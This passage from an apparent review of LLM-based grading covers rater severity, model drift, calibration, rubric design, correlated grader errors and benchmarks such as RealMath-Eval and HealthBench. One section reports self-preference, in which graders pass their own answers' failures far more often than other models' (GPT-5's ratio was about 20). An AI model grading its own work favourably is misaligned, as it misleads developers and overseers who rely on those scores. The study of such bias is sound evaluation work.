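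Differences between graders accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores in Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, but only 0.2% in Lin's. The two results are probably compatible, because most of Lin's questions had an official answer to grade against, which the Portuguese essays lack, and Lin's graders came from only two model families.

Rewording the rubric can change which graders are strict. Sunkavalli ranked graders by severity under the original rubric and under a paraphrase, then compared the two orders using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when they are identical. The correlation was 0.89 in Portuguese but 0.56 in English, below the audit's threshold of 0.8. In English, how strict a model appears may therefore depend partly on the rubric's wording.

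Severity also varies with the quality of the essay. The models averaged 62 points above the human marks on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 below them on the strongest fifth. Some of this is an artifact, because essays with very high human marks include some that were marked too generously, and any second grader will tend to score those lower. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's marks and measured severity against the other's. The models still squeezed scores toward the middle on two of the four essay sets, but they didn't on the third, and they spread scores out on the fourth.

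In *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about some older models, including ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report high accuracy and smaller rater effects, but caution that their sample was small. Sunkavalli's audit is also limited because it accessed every model through one platform and capped the length of replies, which prevented the models from writing out their reasoning before scoring. None of its models is as recent as those in Lin's experiment.

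### When the model changes

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider.

| Change of model | Older model's severity | Newer model's severity | Shift | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
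| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

(Severity is in points relative to the human marks, and a negative number means stricter. Some shifts differ by a point from the rounded figures.)

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce, and they went in different directions. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would see scores fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. The provider might also withdraw the old version before anyone can compare the two. This happened during the audit, when Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 before the scheduled run on the English essays.

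Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which a new version changes severity while its agreement with human marks stays the same. The data refuted this. Agreement, measured by QWK, clearly changed in four of the five pairs, and the result for the Llama models was inconclusive. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, QWK fell from 0.36 to 0.25 but correlation rose slightly, so someone who monitored only correlation would have missed the fall in agreement.

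Re-marking a small set of essays with both versions is a more direct check. In Sunkavalli's resampling tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, the 19-point Opus shift, needed about 100 essays.

### Rankings and halo

Correcting for differences in graders' severity might change which grader agrees best with people. Sunkavalli estimated each model's severity on half of the Portuguese essays, subtracted it from the model's scores on the other half and ranked the models by QWK again. Sixteen pairs of models swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of only 0.029, and chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.107. This null result rules out large reversals but not small ones.

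Sunkavalli had predicted that models would show a stronger halo effect than trained raters. The audit measures this effect as the correlation that remains between a grader's criterion marks after a statistical model removes the effects of essay quality, severity and the difficulty of each criterion. The correlation averaged 0.264 for the models and 0.148 for the human raters, a difference narrowly above the 0.10 that the pre-registered test required it to exceed.

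But the models had marked the Portuguese essays, while the raters had marked two sets of English ones on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the models mark those English essays on the raters' own criteria. On one set, the models' median was 0.19, and the two raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the models' median was 0.37, and the raters' figures were 0.53 and 0.59. No model showed more halo than the rater with the higher figure.

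Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether human raters or LLM graders have more halo, and that seems right. The human raters' values were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and rose to between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the LLM graders. A measure that changes this much with the comparison group can't settle the question. Sunkavalli also acknowledges running the second check only after seeing the first result, and might not have run it if the prediction had failed.

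In a smaller experiment, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call. This supports using one call per criterion more directly than the evidence described earlier, although the experiment covered only 125 essays and was not pre-registered.

### Why averaging doesn't correct a score

Running a grader several times and averaging the results is a common way to make its scores more reliable. To see what this can fix, write a grader's error on one essay as b + d + e. Here b is its severity, d is its particular disagreement with the reference about this essay, and e is noise that changes from run to run. Averaging k runs leaves b and d as they were and divides the variance of e by k. If the three parts are independent, then

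expected squared error = b² + var(d) + var(e)/k.

With three runs averaged, Claude Sonnet 4.6's root-mean-square error on the Portuguese essays was 243 points. The square of that error is about 59,000, and the model's severity of 189 points accounts for about 35,700 of it. If the model's runs varied as much as the panel's did on average, this variation contributed only about 600, so averaging many more runs would reduce the error only from 243 points to about 242.

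The graders were quite repeatable. Sunkavalli measures repeatability as the variance between essays divided by that variance plus the run-to-run noise. Nine of the twelve models reached 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two runs. Much of the remaining noise came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word and was 0.7 in the audit. At a temperature of 0, one model returned identical scores every time, but no model's severity moved by more than 9 points. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a grader more consistent without making its scores more correct.

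Averaging scores from different models can cancel out severity only if some models are too strict and others too lenient. Eleven of these twelve were strict relative to the human marks, so the panel's average would still be about 88 points below those marks.

### What calibration repaired

Calibration means having people mark a sample of essays, measuring how the grader's scores differ from theirs, and adjusting the rest of its scores accordingly. Sunkavalli tested several methods on the Portuguese essays after the main audit. Without calibration, the models' typical error averaged 191 points. Correcting for each model's average severity reduced this to 167 when severity was estimated from 10 human-marked essays, and to 160 with 100 essays. Fitting a straight line between the two sets of scores did slightly better, at 154. A more flexible method did worse, at 178, probably because 100 essays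 were too few for it.

Most of the error therefore remained. Calibration removes the part that all of a grader's scores share, but not its disagreements about particular essays. (Some of those disagreements must reflect errors in the human marks, which no adjustment to the grader can remove.)

With a pass mark of 600 and no calibration, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human marks. Calibrating on 100 essays cut the wrong fails to 10% but raised the wrong passes to 16%, so 26% of students would still have received the wrong result.

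Calibration worked much better for averages. When the grader changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the false decline from 133 points to about zero, though any one calibration could still be off by 13 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a similar correction for pass/fail marks, which uses human-labeled examples to estimate how often a grader passes good and bad answers, then adjusts the average. This may be enough for a developer comparing two AI systems, but it doesn't ensure that an individual student's mark is right.

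A calibration may also not carry over to a new setting. When Sunkavalli's models gave one overall score instead of five criterion marks, some became much stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues) tested 27 prompts with each of three models on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. The amount of detail in the criteria explained 57% of the variation in error between prompts for Gemini 3 Flash, but had no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. At each university, the worst combination of model and prompt was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark. Anyone who changes the prompt or rubric should therefore calibrate again.

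### Clearer rubrics and more agreement

Graders may disagree because the rubric is unclear. If so, rewriting the disputed parts should make them agree more. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in October in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using three benchmarks that already had human marks. They divided the rubrics into 75 clauses and had five models mark a sample of answers on each clause. Three of the models were from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google.

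Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the graders disagreed most. For each quality that the rubric measured, it rewrote up to half of the clauses and never more than five. It saw the disputed answers and the graders' reasons, but no human marks. Almost any edit that adds examples or context might raise agreement, so as a control it also used the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. The full experiment took 129,770 requests.

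| Answers | Grader agreement, against the original rubric | Grader agreement, against the control | Agreement with people, against the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Dialogue replies | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

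(Each cell gives the change from rewriting the disputed clauses, with its 95% confidence interval. Grader agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people uses a different statistic in each row.)

Only the two increases in grader agreement on news summaries remained significant after Han and Kim corrected for making nine comparisons. On those summaries, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646 when the disputed clauses were rewritten, compared with 0.572 under the control. Rewriting the disputed clauses in particular therefore made the graders agree more with each other, but did not detectably improve their agreement with the experts. On all three benchmarks, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting random ones, although every interval for the difference includes zero.

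This could happen with the ice question. Graders might disagree about whether "gets bigger when it freezes" earns the lattice point. An editor that sees only their disagreement could add "accept any mention of expansion" to the rubric, and every grader would then award 4 points. If the teacher who wrote the rubric wanted answers to mention the lattice structure, all the graders would now be wrong instead of only some. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human marks or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

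The results for the other two benchmarks are weaker evidence. On medical conversations, the procedure rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the answers. Han and Kim also did not test whether agreement with people stayed equivalent, so it may have improved slightly even on news summaries. After the rewriting, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite changed their scores less often across repeated runs on the summaries, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 changed theirs more often.

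### What agreement shows about correctness

When an answer has one correct score, two graders who disagree can't both be right. If they disagree on 20% of yes/no marks, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. The same reasoning applies to severity. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 219 points apart on the same essays, so at least one of them must be off by 109 points or more on average, unless the range of legitimate scores is very wide. This conclusion doesn't depend on Sunkavalli's human marks.

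High agreement sets no such limit on error, and it is weaker evidence that marks are correct when graders tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two graders are each wrong on 10% of yes/no marks. If their errors are independent, they are wrong on only about 1.2% of the marks they agree on. If they always make the same errors, that figure is 10%, the same as for one grader alone.

Real graders fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten graders (five open-weight models with two prompts each) choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors, r, was 0.206. By a standard approximation, n graders with correlated errors provide as much information as

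n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, which for these ten is about 3.5. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so even a thousand such graders would be worth fewer than five independent ones. For a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, and the three were worth about 1.4. That panel's majority vote was still right much more often than the ten graders' (93% against 60%), so independence is no substitute for accuracy. But when three accurate models agree, they provide much less confirmation than three separate opinions would.

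Graders that mark against rubrics show a similar pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM graders with cheaper classifiers and looked at the answers that one classifier got most confidently wrong, according to human labels. The LLM graders gave the same wrong mark 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the labels, but the classifier and the LLM graders clearly aren't independent checks on each other.

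Agreement seems to be better evidence when graders have something definite to check. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM graders with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. When they judged whether the language was acceptable, the average correlation was 0.356 between two models and 0.357 between two people, but only 0.207 between a model and a person. When they judged whether the answer met the verifiable requirements of the task, the correlation between a model and a person rose to 0.418, much closer to the 0.474 between two people.

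Even that comparison depends on the reference. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each model with the average of the three raters, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519, which makes the models appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other. The correlation rose because an average of three people's marks is less noisy than one person's. A fair test compares the model and a person with the same reference, which has to come from outside the panel of graders because the panel's consensus includes any mistakes its members share.

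## How far graders miss the correct score

*RealMath-Eval* (June 2026) compares LLM graders with human experts on 224 real exam answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and conic sections. Experts marked each answer step by step, and reviewers corrected any marks they judged unreasonable. About 43% of the answers are of middling quality, so their scores depend on how much partial credit the student deserves.

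Four models graded the answers. Each received the problem, the student's work and a reference solution with running totals beside its steps. A total of 3 beside a step means the student earns 3 points if everything up to that step is correct. The prompt included an instruction to analyze the work before giving a score.

| Grader | Exactly right | Off by 2 or more points | Off by 5 or more points | Off by 2 or more on model-written answers |
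|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 7.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 11.2% | 43.4% |
| Second human (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% | 0% | – |

The second human marked a random 50 of the answers without seeing the first marks. The two marks differed by one point on nine answers and never by more. With no larger differences in a sample of 50, the true rate of such differences could be as high as about 6%, still far below the best model's 26.3%. The rubric was therefore clear enough for two people to apply it in nearly the same way.

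### Credit that the rubric doesn't give

*RealMath-Eval* sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two or more points. In 26, the model and the human markers disagreed about how heavily to penalize a slip in calculation or copying, and the model often gave credit for later work that depended on the mistake. In 20, it was too forgiving of a gap in the argument, such as a condition that the student never proved. The other 18 concerned skipped steps or unusual presentation. No answers fell into the category for valid methods missing from the rubric, so the disagreements don't seem to come from human markers rejecting unusual solutions.

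In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x, which equals sin 2x, with 2 sin 2x. The experts gave 2 points out of 14, because the student did the rest of the work on the wrong function. Gemini 3 Pro gave 11. It called the substitution a "Major Error", gave the right expression and noted that the wrong function has the right minimum by coincidence, but it still awarded credit for the later steps as "Error Carried Forward". Under this rubric, a solution earns no points after a wrong step, although carrying errors forward is a legitimate convention in some exams.

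Another student checked only the first few terms of a sequence before concluding that it was geometric, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out both faults but deducted only one point for the missing proof. It gave 10 out of 14, while the experts gave 5. In both cases, the grader identified the student's mistake but either lacked or didn't apply the correct deduction. Its comments might still be useful to a student, even though its scores would be misleading.

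The prompt may have caused some of this leniency. The grader was instructed to award partial credit and to reward correct reasoning "even if presentation could be improved", while the rubric takes points off for missing steps. A third student found the right area for a triangle without showing the algebra. The experts gave 9 out of 14, but Gemini 3 Pro gave full marks because the student's mention of the law of cosines "implies this step was performed". A grader told to overlook presentation could reasonably give that score. Even without any of the 18 disagreements about skipped steps and presentation, Gemini 3 Pro would still be off by two or more points on about 21% of the answers.

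### Why students' answers are harder to grade

All four graders did better on answers that models had written. The team had small open-weight models answer the same 14 problems in the role of a high-school student, and human experts marked these answers in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of large misses fell from 28.7% to 12.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2's fell less, from 48.7% to 43.4%.

*RealMath-Eval* suggests that students' mistakes are less predictable than those of language models. The team split the faulty passages into steps and measured how much probability a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave to the start of each next step. The measure averaged 0.33 for the model-written errors and 0.11 for the students' errors. Two other small models showed the same pattern. The result fits the idea that graders have trouble with unfamiliar reasoning, but it compares two collections of answers rather than the well-graded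 and badly graded answers within one collection.

Untidy writing seems to explain little of the difference. When the team had a model rewrite 72 badly graded student answers in textbook style, 64 still received scores that were off by two or more points. Some of the other eight would probably have improved anyway, since answers chosen for their large grading errors tend to be graded more accurately the second time. Transcription and translation errors are another possible cause, and they are harder to rule out. Only the students' work went through handwriting recognition and translation into English, and although the team checked the transcriptions against images of the originals, small errors could remain.

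A developer who tests a grader only on model-written answers may overestimate how well it will mark students' work. GPT-5.2 missed the correct score by a large margin about one and a half times as often on students' work as on model-written work, and Gemini 3 Pro did so more than twice as often.

### How graders can agree and still miss

Lin's graders had an ICC of 0.922, which seems hard to reconcile with these errors. Part of the explanation is that agreement coefficients compare the size of the errors with the spread of the scores. Suppose that students' scores on a 14-point problem have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and that a grader's scores have the same average and spread. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the average squared difference between them would be 2 × 4.5², or 40.5. The mean squared error of Qwen 3.5 Plus in *RealMath-Eval* was 2.67. With that error,

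QWK = 1 − 2.67/40.5 = 0.93.

A grader could have a QWK of 0.93 against the correct scores and still be off by two or more points on a quarter of the answers. The coefficient would be high because the grader rarely confuses a very weak answer with a very strong one. For a student near a pass mark, a two-point error may matter more than whether the grader can tell those extremes apart.

Lin's figure also measures agreement between graders, so it would not show whether all of them were too generous with half-right answers. And Lin's graders marked only model-written answers, which the four graders above scored more accurately than students' work.

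Some sets of graders agree less closely. In *RealMath-Eval*, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 1.6 points for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so their scores must have differed from each other by at least 1.1 points on the same measure. A detailed answer key doesn't guarantee that graders will agree on how much a flawed derivation is worth.

### When a grader marks its own answers

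A grader might also be more lenient toward its own answers, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) dealt with this by using criteria that a program can check. Twelve models each wrote answers and graded all twelve models' answers, and the program determined which criteria each answer had failed.

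Some criteria came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". Others came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from which the study took 177 problems and turned 5,685 software tests into yes/no criteria. For each grader, the study then calculated

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that it passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

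Suppose a grader wrongly passes 30% of the criteria that its own answers fail and 20% of those that other models' answers fail. Its ratio is 1.5. A grader that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1. Writing better answers doesn't give a model an advantage, because the ratio counts only criteria that an answer fails. The calculation leaves out other models from the grader's family, since the grader may favor those too.

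On the programming tests, eight of the twelve graders had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's was 20.2 (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 24.6), even though 97% of its marks were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, and Gemma 3 27B's was 1.0. On IFEval, the ratios were much smaller, and Pombal and colleagues count only two as statistically significant.

A large ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large change in scores. A grader that wrongly passes 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' has a ratio of 20, but if it fails few tests, these errors raise its score only slightly. GPT-5's ratio shows that its errors are very unevenly distributed, but it doesn't show how many there are.

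A strong model's rare mistakes might also be subtle enough to fool any grader. To test this, the study grouped answers by how accurately all twelve graders had marked them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, but the ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from the same company, fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, a result that could easily be due to chance.

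Even GPT-5's result may not come from recognizing its own style. A model that misunderstands a programming problem may write incorrect code and then pass it because of the same misunderstanding. Grouping answers by their average difficulty can't rule this out, because an answer may be hard only for the model that wrote it. In either case, the remedy is to use a different model as the grader from the one that wrote the answers.

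HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, includes more subjective criteria, such as whether a reply communicates well. No program can check these, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five graders as the reference. The ratios were between 0.7 and 1.5, with GPT-5 again the highest. After an adjustment for each grader's general severity, GPT-5's scores for its own replies were 4.6 points above the reference on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B's were 10.9 points above. But five of the twelve graders scored their own replies slightly below the reference.

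These figures are weaker evidence than the programming figures because GPT-5 had no vote in the reference, and it may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the five graders about its own reply. The study found more self-preference on criteria that penalize a fault, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, than on criteria about accuracy or following instructions. But the largest ratios came from software tests, so making a criterion objective doesn't remove self-preference.

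A majority vote of five graders from different model families reduced self-preference on IFEval but didn't eliminate it. Dropping the criteria on which graders disagreed most also helped, but increasing reasoning effort did not.

### Rewriting the rubric

Many people try to improve a grader by giving it a longer or more carefully engineered prompt. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compares five ways to set up the grading. The simplest puts the whole rubric in one prompt and asks for one score. The others grade each rubric item in a separate call, split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, use software called DSPy to search for a better prompt, or have a model rewrite the rubric.

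The report used four sets of expert-marked material: 235 student essays, 48 written answers about biology techniques, transcripts of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 replies to harmful requests. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, one of five models tested. Each figure is the average distance between the model's score and the expert score, adjusted for the length of the scoring scale, so lower is better.

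| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA-ordering transcripts | Replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, one call | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| One call per item | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Weighted subcriteria | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| Prompt found by DSPy | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The simplest method was the best or close to the best in every column. Dev and colleagues emphasize that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this was relative to weaker models that also had the whole rubric in one prompt. The reduction therefore shows the benefit of a better model, not of a simpler method. The evidence for the simplest method comes from the table, where many of the differences on essays and biology answers are too small to be meaningful.

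Some of the complicated methods also seem to have failed for reasons specific to one prompt. On the DNA transcripts, four of the five models had exactly the same error and test statistic with the DSPy prompt. This suggests that the prompt led all four to give the same scores whatever the transcripts contained. DSPy had tuned the prompt on synthetic examples, and Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompt overfitted to them. A team with enough real marked answers might get better results from DSPy.

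The RAND report also compared GPT-4.1 with three research assistants who were not experts. On the biology answers, the assistants had an average error of 0.187, against the model's 0.120, but the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. In *RealMath-Eval*, the second human marker was far more accurate than any model. The results don't conflict, because that marker was applying a familiar kind of rubric to school mathematics, while the RAND assistants had taken no more than introductory biology in college. The RAND report tested no recent models and no reasoning models.

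### Short prompts and long ones

Kucia and colleagues tested whether describing each score level helps. Their short prompt lists the qualities to score, such as grammar or organization, and gives the scale. The long prompt adds the full rubric text. Five open-weight models graded three collections of essays with both prompts.

The study concludes that short prompts generally work better for scoring several qualities separately, but results differed across its three essay collections. On DREsS, which has 8,487 essays by learners of English with three separate marks each, scores from the short prompt agreed better with the human marks than scores from the full rubric for all five models. On ELLIPSE, which has 6,482 essays with six marks each, the short prompt did better for two models, the full rubric did better for two, and the prompts tied for the fifth. On ASAP 2.0, which has 24,728 essays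 with one overall mark each, the full rubric did better for all five. With Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric raised QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 on ASAP 2.0 but lowered it from 0.41 to 0.39 on DREsS.

A change in severity could explain much of this. All five models scored below the human marks on average in every condition. In 14 of the 15 comparisons between the two prompts, the prompt with the higher QWK also had an average score closer to the human average, and in the other comparison QWK was tied. The full rubric made Llama 3.1 70B less harsh on ASAP 2.0, moving its average from 0.39 points below the human marks to 0.05 below, but harsher on DREsS. If severity is the main cause, adjusting the scores with a small sample of human marks might remove most of the short prompt's advantage.

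Graders scored the essays too harshly, whereas the grader in the mathematics examples was too generous. An instruction to be stricter might therefore help with mathematics and hurt with essays. With the short prompt, a grader sees only the word "organization" and has to supply its own standard, a drawback that QWK doesn't measure.

### One criterion at a time

Scoring each criterion in a separate call should make it harder for a grader to skip one, and in Sunkavalli's small experiment, it also seemed to weaken the halo effect. Whether it makes scores more accurate seems to depend on the model and the task.

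In the RAND comparison, each biology question had its own list of 1 to 22 items to look for. Grading each item in a separate call reduced the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.263 to 0.155, and reduced the errors of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini by smaller amounts. The two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did slightly worse with separate calls. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but they fit Dev and colleagues' explanation that small models have trouble handling many criteria at once. On the DNA transcripts, separate calls increased the error of all five models.

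Hong and colleagues compared their system, RULERS, with alternatives that included a method using a separate call for each quality. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the separate calls improved agreement with human scores on three of four datasets, but on summaries they reduced agreement (QWK) from 0.33 to 0.09. Pombal and colleagues tested open-weight models on IFEval and found slightly higher self-preference when the grader was given one criterion at a time than when it was given them all together. Self-preference was much higher still when the grader compared two answers directly.

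It would be sensible to use separate calls when the model is small or the list is long, and to check the result against some human marks. A capable grader with a short rubric probably doesn't need separate calls.

### Quoted evidence and human marks

RULERS combines several of these ideas. A model first turns the human rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every answer. The grader then marks each item and cites evidence from the text. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the marks to the human scale.

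The table shows the QWK between human scores and scores produced with GPT-4o mini. DREsS here uses a total score, SummHF contains summaries, and WebNLG contains short texts generated from structured data.

| Method | ASAP 2.0 | DREsS | SummHF | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, one call | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| The same, calibrated on 200 human scores | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
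| One call per quality | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| RULERS without quoted evidence | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Full RULERS | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

RULERS did best on all four datasets with this grader, although with two Llama models a simpler checklist method did better on the summaries. Calibrating the simplest method on the same 200 examples produced between a third and just over half of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from learning how these particular people score, rather than from better grading. The simplest method gives only one number to calibrate, while RULERS gives several marks and other signals, so its statistical model can learn from the human scores how much weight each should get.

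Quoted evidence contributed little to accuracy. Removing it lowered QWK in all four comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.05, and each drop is small enough to be noise. A better reason to require quotations is that a person can check them quickly. But in the trigonometry example, the grader could have quoted every line accurately and still given 11 out of 14.

These gains also depend on the baseline RULERS is compared with. Using the whole rubric and no calibration, Hong and colleagues report a QWK of 0.20 for Llama 3.1 8B on ASAP 2.0, while Kucia and colleagues report 0.46 for the same model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures are 0.48 and 0.60. The two teams worded their prompts differently and may have used different essays, but the gaps between their results are larger than many of the differences between methods. RULERS with Llama 3.1 70B reaches 0.72, which is 0.24 above the lower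 figure and 0.12 above the higher one.

### Worked examples and second looks

*RealMath-Eval* tested whether marked examples help graders by adding two to each prompt, one strong and one weak, both from real students answering the same problem. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of large misses fell from 28.7% to 26.0%, but Qwen 3.5 Plus's rose from 26.3% to 27.5%. With 224 answers, each rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so neither change is strong evidence that the examples helped or hurt.

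Two examples may be too few to teach this standard. A strong answer and a weak one show only the ends of the scale, but graders often misjudge how much to deduct for an error in the middle of an otherwise plausible solution. Examples with the same kinds of error might work better, but someone would have to mark them and choose the right ones for each problem.

Asking Gemini 3 Pro to take more care didn't help either. Its rate of large misses was 28.7% originally, 34.8% when the prompt required it to verify each step before scoring, 33.9% when the prompt asked it to work out where an unclear solution was heading, and 31.2% when several model calls voted on the score. Chance could account for these increases. The verification prompt and the prompt about unclear solutions both kept the original instruction to overlook presentation, and the prompt about unclear solutions also told the model to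 choose the most charitable interpretation. None of these tests shows what would happen if the prompt stated plainly that work after an error earns no credit.

### Rubrics written by models

All of these methods start from a rubric that a person wrote. For many tasks no such rubric exists, so developers have a model write one. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this lowers accuracy. Its benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, and the grader has to choose the one that people preferred. For each pair, experts also wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes/no criteria, using only the instruction and not the answers.

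With no rubric, GPT-5.1 chose correctly 51.5% of the time, about the same as chance. With a rubric it wrote itself, it reached 54.6%, and with the human rubric, 82.9%. Across seven models, the human rubrics beat the model-written ones by 22 to 28 percentage points. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o mini was right 48.0% of the time with four rubrics of its own and 46.8% with 32. More human-written criteria did help Gemini 3 Flash, which improved from 75.4% with two to 85.3% with eight.

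The model-written rubrics often missed the point of the task. In one example, a user asks how much 120,000 will grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and request it. The model's rubric instead checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and penalizes one that requests the rate. Across five methods for generating rubrics, between 54% and 76% of the criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinated", which is too strong, since a criterion can be reasonable even if the experts didn't think of it. But the methods also recovered only 26% to 54% of the criteria that the experts did write.

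The gap is probably not the same size in ordinary grading, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including ones where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and because choosing between two answers is a different task from scoring one. The results still help explain why RULERS can benefit from a model-written checklist. In RULERS, a human rubric already sets out what matters, and the model only converts it into a checklist. This conversion can also go wrong, as RAND's rewritten rubric for replies to harmful requests shows.

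Even with the human rubrics, the graders chose the wrong answer at least 15% of the time. Some of those choices may reflect ambiguity about which answer is better, but others are the same kind of mistake as the 11 out of 14 in trigonometry. One rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste into a program. The grader wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B anyway because it diagnosed the problem better.

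## How rubric scoring is used to test and train models

How much a wrong mark matters depends on how the score is used. In a benchmark, the grader's errors lead developers to misjudge the model being tested. In training, the model learns from those errors. Some researchers test the grader itself by giving it work whose correct score they already know, so they can identify wrong marks.

### How HealthBench builds and checks its rubrics

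HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in total according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. In examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The grader, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and classifies the answer as meeting the criterion or not. Software then adds up the points and divides the sum by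 the total positive points available.

To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 marks from 186 physicians, usually two for each answer-criterion pair. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these marks. The F1 for a verdict such as "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that match the physicians' marks with the share of the physicians' "met" marks that the grader also gives. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would get only 0.44, even though 77% of the physicians' marks were "met".

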